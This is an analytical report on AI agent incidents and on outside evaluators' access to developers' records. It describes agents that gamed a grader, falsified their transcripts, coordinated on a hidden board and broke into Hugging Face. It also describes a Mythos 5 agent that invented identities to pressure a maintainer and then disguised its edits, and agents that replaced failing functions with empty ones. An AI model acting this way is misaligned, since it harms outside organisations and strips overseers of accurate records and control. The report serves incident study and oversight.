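Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader rather than steal answers. When the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the grader for about 60 and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30. But the two motives overlap, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the grader had treated them. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely. The table is good evidence that nearly all of these agents wanted something connected with their test, but weaker evidence of what they wanted most.

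Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Even if the search caught only a quarter of the real cases, the total would be at most 24 out of about 1,300.

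Some agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers, which is more credible because they took real risks with their own runs. But they often had little to lose. Many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, and recruiters used this belief to pressure them. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

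Investigators learned little from the logs about how common these tendencies are. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI also selected the transcripts because the agents in them had used the board, so an agent that gave up on an impossible task, or never looked for a way round the rules, would not be in the data. To measure how common the tendencies are, investigators would need a random sample of all ExploitGym runs.

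### Records the agents had altered

Because the agents believed that a grader read their transcripts, they also had a reason to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. A falsified transcript might show a different command from the one the computer had run, or a result that the command had not produced.

All the alterations the investigators found were small and easy to spot, such as a test command that returned a made-up word. The 7% figure is probably too low, because the AI search missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that founded the board. Far more agents were interested in the idea, at least 20% by a strict definition and around half by looser ones.

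An agent could have hidden something important by altering its record perfectly, since the transcript would then show nothing wrong. Wijk and colleagues reply that, if this had happened, they would expect to find other attempts that were more sophisticated than the crude tests they saw but still left traces. They also saw many agents try to delete earlier entries, but found none that succeeded by 13 July. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on searches that are known to miss cases.

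The small alterations have little effect on the main findings. Even if all 96 agents had taken part in the attack and an investigator discarded their transcripts, about 600 participants would remain. Alterations could more easily distort the record of a single agent's actions, so it helps to check that record against evidence the agent couldn't access. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time.

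Agents could also have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had already gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think this is unlikely, because they saw no successful deletions and the agents had little reason to make any.

### When AI does most of the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read each million. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided. The agents ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages, some of which the investigators never had time to read.

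The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A model that sorted messages by purpose did poorly at separating attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the grader, so the investigators merged the two categories.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the write-up, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the action.

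This bias affects judgements about whether an agent meant to deceive someone more than it affects counts of messages on the board, because a charitable reader will find fewer cases of intended deception. Wijk and colleagues report that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to from automated checks. That finding is less secure than the size of the search suggests, and they say they could have missed stronger examples.

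GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would have removed that conflict of interest, though it might have been just as charitable. Having people read more randomly chosen passages would also help. The investigators mostly read passages that the AI analysts had picked out, so they would probably have missed any event that the analysts overlooked.

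The investigators believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. The AI analysts were most useful when their answers were easy to check, as when one identified the exact action that had posted a message.

### How OpenAI's account compares

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the independent report. Agreement between the two is only partly independent confirmation, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation and had supplied all the data for it.

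OpenAI's report says much more about which systems the agents reached and how the company responded than about what the agents were thinking. A commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that the report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Wijk and colleagues include about thirty excerpts of this reasoning, the most OpenAI would allow, and paraphrase others.

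The reports also describe the motive differently. OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Wijk and colleagues say that many of the agents had decided their tasks were impossible and were trying to make the grader pass them anyway. The labels in the table above give some support to both accounts, but OpenAI's makes the agents sound more like overeager problem-solvers and less like cheats. A shorter OpenAI post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), comes closer to the investigators' view by calling the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

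OpenAI's report also says that agents had been leaving one another messages since May, during training, and that OpenAI trained the research model while they could do this. It had also trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The habit of looking for a shared board may therefore have come partly from training. A reader with only the July logs could mistake it for a spontaneous discovery, because agents that find the board write things like "OH MY GOD!" The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that, by OpenAI's own account, training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

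OpenAI had some of this evidence before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In its own report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

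The report's most reassuring claim, as quoted by CyberScoop, is that the models' propensity to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and control software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This claim is harder to assess because the investigators did not test it; the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope of their inquiry. The claim is also about propensity, not capability, and a hundredfold drop could still leave many incidents if a company runs enough agents.

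## Which capabilities came to light outside benchmarks?

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well agents exploit known flaws, and learned from a real attack that hundreds of agents could also organise themselves. Other unexpected abilities have appeared in a software project, two more sets of security tests that went wrong, and a biology laboratory. Many of the reports come from people who work for the model's developer or ran the faulty test, so it helps to ask the same three questions about each report.

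If a model had already done similar things in tests, a new case may be better evidence of what it tends to do than of what it can do. Someone who picks the problem, divides it up and throws away the bad results may be doing the hardest part, and Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 spying campaign left unclear how much people contributed. A second success by another team makes it less likely that the first depended on luck or on some unreported detail.

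### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, but it kept having memory errors. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such errors when it turns source code into something a computer can run. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude agents translate the whole tool into Rust. He reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the Zig version had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files, and that the agents produced a working translation in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

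He ran about 50 workflows, most of which repeated the same cycle. One agent wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. When they had translated every file, none of the code worked. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun's existing test suite passed on all six platforms. On one platform, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

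The port is larger than any benchmark task described so far. Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours, and METR considers its time-horizon estimates unreliable above 16 hours. But the port went less far beyond earlier tests than these totals suggest, because 6,000 hours spread over 1,448 files is about four hours per file, and METR had already estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks half the time. Succeeding half the time would be of little use without a way to tell which files were wrong, but the compiler and the tests exposed many of the failures, so the agents could keep trying. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can combine many medium-sized tasks into one working product when they have a reliable way to find mistakes.

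Sumner also did a lot himself. He decided to translate the code as literally as possible and leave improvements for later. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried them on three files before starting on the rest. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began undoing each other's work, and he had Claude change the workflow's instructions. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped within hours. He had once ported a similar program by hand, and someone without that experience might have missed these problems or taken longer to fix them.

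Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using a model his employer had not yet released. He discloses this, along with the false starts and 19 regressions (things that had worked before but broke in the new version). His team has fixed all 19, but they show that passing the whole test suite did not guarantee a faithful translation. Willison (2026) offers some outside confirmation of the result. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so Anthropic evidently ships the new version to customers. This doesn't confirm Sumner's account of how he and the agents produced it.

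Anthropic says that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, so the Bun port was probably not a fluke. But these developers work for the company that makes the model and know its tools unusually well, so a port by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

### Unrequested attacks on real systems

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' usual filters against misuse. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, then searched all the runs using automated scans and expert review. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live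 internet, in ten of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them. After someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

A score for solving the simulated network would not have shown any of this. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in its tests. The case shows that Mythos 5 can plan a deception and keep it up over many steps without anyone suggesting it. It is much weaker evidence that the model can deceive a careful person, because the most serious attempts failed, though AISI says several failed only narrowly.

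The agents' propensities are harder to judge. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible by permitted means. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behavior.

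AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that its targets were real, or how far it thought they were part of the exercise. This matters more for propensity than for capability. Writing a persuasive message to a maintainer takes the same skill whether or not the agent thinks he exists, but if it doesn't think so, the message doesn't show that it will deceive a real person.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 past test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The resulting report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.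 The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the report had not noticed the break-ins.

The models broke in using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic already tests its models on harder skills, including finding unknown vulnerabilities, so the break-ins added little to what it knew about their hacking ability. It learned more from how the models reacted to signs that the targets were real.

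| Model | Runs | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Noted that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that a system it had already broken into was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 based its decision partly on the year shown by the computers, 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. It then published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The mistake came partly from a lack of ability, since the model misread good evidence about its situation. A developer that treated the whole episode as a bad propensity might train the model to be more cautious without fixing its poor reasoning.

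The internal research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also says three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, so the strength of the clues may have mattered as much as the model.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI. However, Anthropic's later simulations did not reproduce the most worrying behaviour, attacking a system that the model recognises as real.

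### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude agents that had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists asked the agents to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, a string of short DNA repeats sits beside the enzyme's gene. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned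 into a gene-editing tool. People then carried out the laboratory experiments. The scientists don't yet know what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the system's enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein.

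Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he says the new finding matches it. *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, from the Russian news site The Insider, gives more detail from his interview with the New York Times. Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year ago, using the same experimental data that Anthropic's agents had supposedly found by themselves. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude.

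In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says that information about his research may have reached the model through its training, or that Anthropic's scientists may have contributed more knowledge and direction than the announcement suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible, and he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

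It is also possible that the two groups found the same thing independently, which is common in science. Each possibility would make the case evidence of a different ability:

- If the model had learned about the system from Mestre's drafts, the agent may have recognised a pattern that a person had already described, much as some models recalled the published fixes to SWE-bench problems.
- If Anthropic's scientists guided the search closely, the case shows that agents can do a huge amount of searching for experts who know what to look for.
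- If neither happened, the agents worked out in 21 hours something that a skilled person had also noticed. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for this kind of search.

The scientists' expertise may have mattered. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. He also noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such a team would know which enzymes are worth searching for and quickly see why the repeats were interesting. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agents did something new by deciding for themselves which patterns in the data were interesting.

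The agents' transcripts should show how detailed the instructions were and whether the agent that found the repeats first came across them in the data. They would be less useful for ruling out the influence of training, since a model can use what it has learned without mentioning it. Anthropic could also repeat the search several times and count how often the agents pick out the same system.

If Mestre is right, his work supports the biology, because a second group has seen the same system, but it weakens the claim that Claude discovered it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a team at Stanford independently described a comparable but distinct system. That is also evidence about viruses, but it doesn't show how much Claude did without help.

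### An ability that close examination found missing

A close look at an agent's work can also reveal that it lacks an ability. Kirgis and colleagues studied two research agents that worked with little human help. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers, and the logs showed poor judgement that a test with a fixed target could not have revealed. These failings probably weren't unique to Claude, because a rerun with another company's model had nearly all of them.

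Agents could translate half a million lines of code but not write an acceptable conference paper. One likely reason is that the agents working on Bun could compare each change with the original code and run the existing tests. A researcher has no such tests and has to judge whether an experiment is worth continuing before anyone knows the answer.

But the projects differed in other ways too. Sumner watched his agents for most of the 11 days and corrected the process when it went wrong. He also used a different model, and his total model usage was about 55 times that of each research project. Evaluators could test how much supervision matters by giving research agents a supervisor who changes the workflow but never suggests an idea, then checking whether reviewers like the papers better.

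### Which kinds of ability tests miss

| Kind of ability | Where it appeared, or was missing | Why fixed tests tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a long project going | The Bun port | Very long tasks cost a lot to build and run |
| Coordination | Sumner's workflows; the Hugging Face attack | Most tests run each agent alone |
| Initiative | The AISI and Anthropic incidents; perhaps the enzyme search | The designers have already decided what the agent should do |
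| Judgement | Missing in the two research projects, and when Mythos 5 misread the date | Automatic scoring needs an answer that a program can check |
| Work with people | The failed attempt to manipulate a maintainer | Few tests include real people |

The evidence is strongest for long projects, because Bun's users can run the finished program. Coordination between agents is also well established. Sumner designed it for his agents, while the agents in the Hugging Face attack developed much of it themselves. AISI saw an intermediate case, in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and later agents reused the accounts and files it had left.

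Most of the well-documented examples of initiative are harmful, partly because a security alert or a public scandal makes evaluators read the transcripts. An agent that repairs a broken computer without being asked triggers no alert, so people may never notice the repair. The known cases therefore probably make initiative look more dangerous than it usually is.

Evidence is thinnest on the ability to work with people. AISI's agents made several attempts to influence people, and the most serious attempts failed. These cases also provide no evidence about more ordinary skills, such as settling a disagreement between colleagues or noticing that a customer has misunderstood.

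### Why one striking case doesn't give a rate

Suppose 5,000 people ask a model to do something remarkable, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰.

The public has a 99.3% chance of hearing of a success if the model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, and an almost 100% chance if it succeeds in half of them. A report of one success therefore establishes that a model can do the task, but it is almost no help in telling these two models apart unless people also know about the failures.

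Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* is more informative in this respect than the enzyme announcement. Two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets, and Anthropic reports that over 20% of the designs worked overall, with rates ranging from 0% on some targets to 90% on others. A biologist can use these figures to decide how many designs to order, though for some targets even a large order might contain no working designs.

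Even when investigators count every run, the rate they find may apply only to their test. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), while Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 (about 0.004%). These rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted attempts, Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Neither is a good estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary use, where developers' safeguards are normally switched on.

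The rate for a single model is uncertain too. In AISI's tests, an unsanctioned action occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models. If the Mythos 5 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its rate would be about 10% to 36%. But some agents found and followed what earlier agents had left behind, so one agent's behaviour may have caused several of the nine cases, and the uncertainty is larger than that interval suggests.

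The missing success rate matters more for some decisions than for others. AISI didn't need one to tighten its controls on internet access, because a single successful attack could have done serious harm. A company considering porting its own software needs one, but Sumner's success doesn't show how many similar projects other developers started and abandoned.

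## What access do evaluators need, and who sets the terms?

An outsider who wants to know how often a model failed, or how much help it had when it succeeded, usually needs records that only the developer holds. So far, developers have mostly decided who sees those records, for how long, and what the outsider may publish.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. METR wants the researchers to be able to read complete transcripts, run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) drew on the methods of accident investigators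 in fields such as aviation to propose a similar list: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

### What each kind of access adds

If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger, its actions alone make this look like a bad decision by the agent. But if the log includes the text of every web page the agent read, an investigator may find that one page contained hidden instructions to send the data. Ezell and colleagues point out that public AI incident databases usually omit sensitive details such as the chain of thought, because companies contribute voluntarily.

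Sometimes the cause is in a tool. In another of their examples, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. When too many requests arrive at once, the order system rejects the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who didn't know about the limit might conclude the agent was bad at its job.

Other causes lie in how the developer built the system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI said several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. If the company found the cause hard to identify, an outsider with only the finished model would have little chance of finding it. A record of what changed, and when, would at least help the outsider choose which changes to test.

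An investigator has to run the model to test claims about its behaviour. A transcript records what an agent did once, under one set of conditions, whereas someone with access to the model can change the instructions or safeguards and see whether the behaviour persists. With that access, outsiders could check OpenAI's claim that its usual safeguards can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely.

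The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to run AI classifiers over the training data to count how often a model behaved similarly during training. If the model often broke rules there and was rewarded for it, that is a plausible cause of the behavior under investigation. For stronger evidence, the developer could retrain the model without part of the data and compare the results. Retraining would cost far more than running classifiers, but METR calls it helpful for more thorough investigations.

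Staff can explain what is missing from the records, such as how someone put a dataset together. The Hugging Face investigators needed such explanations because OpenAI's first set of transcripts left out most of the attack.

Investigators also need time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues could at first process 40 million tokens a minute with their AI analysts, and OpenAI later raised the limit to 180 million and then 400 million. If their 1,300 or so transcripts averaged five million tokens each, or 6.5 billion in total, one full reading would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Twelve readings would take over 32 hours at the first limit and just over three at the last. On a two-day visit, twelve readings at the lower limit would leave almost no time to fix a badly worded search and run it again.

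### What terms have developers offered?

The terms of recent outside reviews vary a lot, even between reviews at the same company.

| Work | What the evaluators could examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Anthropic could veto the review; it made no redactions |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, July to August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
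| Hugging Face inquiry, July to August | Transcripts, messages and interviews with researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; the evaluators could describe the scope and terms |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto the review; it made no redactions |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published in November | Extensive internal data and a private version of the August report | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |

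A veto over publication can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators finish 100 reviews, 60 favourable and 40 critical, and companies block 20 of the critical ones. Readers see 80 reviews, 75% of them favourable, and can't tell that the true share was 60%. If the evaluators can announce each review when it starts, readers will at least notice that 20 never appeared.

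Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout its review of Anthropic's February report, that the review was happening, which made a veto harder to use quietly. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to drop the veto and cover only redactions. Anthropic still had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October under terms agreed earlier. The reviewers made small changes to wording and method after feedback from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

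Seeing unredacted material helps evaluators even when they can't publish it. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR received the draft both with and without redactions. Unlike readers of the public version, a reviewer with both versions can check whether the missing passages weaken the argument.

The evaluators in the OpenAI monitoring test saw a great deal, but the terms were among the most restrictive for readers. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary. The evaluators found security flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. The evaluators expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

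### How independent was the Hugging Face inquiry?

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. But its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had proposed all three questions in July.

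OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question is reasonable because so many of the benchmark's tasks are impossible, but it is also the one most likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has attacked a real company has an obvious safety benefit, but it also meant that nobody could rerun the test to see how easily different instructions would have improved the agents' behavior. OpenAI could have let a few people run the model on machines with no outside connection, though after this incident the company would have needed good evidence that the isolation worked.

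Critics objected to these limits and to OpenAI's control over the final text. Some said that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, since OpenAI could withhold future access from investigators whose findings it disliked. They wanted inquiries more like official air crash investigations, with editorial independence and, for serious incidents, a legal duty to cooperate.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about future access. In a footnote to the report, they write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, and say that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked.

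The admission probably matters more for emphasis and tone than for the number of agents on the message board, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been blunter. But OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice. If it had mainly wanted to hide the extent of the attack, it would have had little reason to provide another thousand transcripts after they reported that their data was incomplete.

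METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credit for the analysis. It can afford to refuse fees because it has other funding. METR's *Updates* (2026) reports funding commitments of around $71 million over six months. Independent funding doesn't remove the pressure, however, because even a well-funded evaluator needs the company to grant access.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that these evaluators could follow a model's development instead of testing only the finished product.

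Anthropic announced the first results on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

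METR can also describe a redaction in general terms and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. So far METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators at a middle level of access see less but can still publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

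Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm that sells a developer's products to its own clients could lose money by publishing a damaging report, even if it owns no shares in the developer.

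OpenAI's pledge has led to fewer public results. OpenAI's monitoring test resembled an embedded evaluation, and METR and Redwood published their summary of it in October, but the work ended in August, before OpenAI made the pledge.

### What closer access has produced

Anthropic had also agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests. Anthropic described an initial term of eight weeks, which both sides could extend. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those of the Hugging Face inquiry and allow METR to examine whether the behaviour was part of a pattern.

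While collecting material for METR's inquiry in August, before METR had published anything, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its earlier review had missed. According to SecurityWeek, a scan of the batch revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. A company that searches its records in good faith can still miss a whole set of them, and preparing material for an outsider gives it a reason to look again.

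As of late November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. The list also omits METR's main November assessment of Anthropic, so METR may have published a report without listing it.

That assessment is the clearest example so far of what deep access can add. In August, Anthropic said it was still below its early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. After studying the company's private data, METR partly disagreed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold.

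According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Adding scores from recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Someone who saw only the public models could more easily argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

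A doubling on this measure doesn't show that AI doubled the pace. If AI caused 60% of the increase, it would have raised the pace only from 1 to 1.6. But researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period, so its effect would be larger when compared with research done without any AI. The word "plausibly" therefore seems about right.

thezvi also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes the finding somewhat more persuasive, since the evaluators were not confirming what they already believed.

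Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but left METR free to publish its main conclusions about risk. The redactions covered much of the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no such bottleneck, and forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend heavily on whether that finding is correct.

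Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public in this assessment, which is much broader than the short list of categories it had announced in October. METR began the work in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's next publications should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

### What can the law compel?

Evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back if companies had to give them access. The European Union's AI Act goes some way towards requiring this for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT.

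Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to check that it is complying. The article doesn't mention logs, but the Commission could ask for them if it needed them for that check. If the information it receives is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a provider that refuses.

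Neither article gives an express right to interview employees. The Commission can question the company, but lawyers may write the answers, and an investigator learns more from the engineer who assembled the data. The powers also belong to the Commission, so an organisation like METR would benefit only if the Commission appointed it. Even then, the Act's confidentiality rules could keep much of what it found from the public.

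Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The value of an audit depends on whether the auditor can choose which logs to open and which staff to question. An auditor who sees only files the company selected could miss most of an incident, as nearly happened in the Hugging Face inquiry. An annual audit can also come long after an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of starting their test, and the main model was already unavailable by the time of the inquiry.

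Existing authorities can act sooner. Tom's Guide mentions an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which has general powers to demand documents and sworn testimony. But the FTC looks for breaches of consumer and competition law, so it may never examine what a model can do. IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with a deadline of 1 October. A senator's letter doesn't by itself compel a reply, though Senate committees can issue subpoenas.

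The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September is voluntary. The companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but under the accord, an evaluator who can't get a document, a log or an interview can only complain publicly, and only if the contract with the company allows it.

### Good reasons for secrecy, and partial remedies

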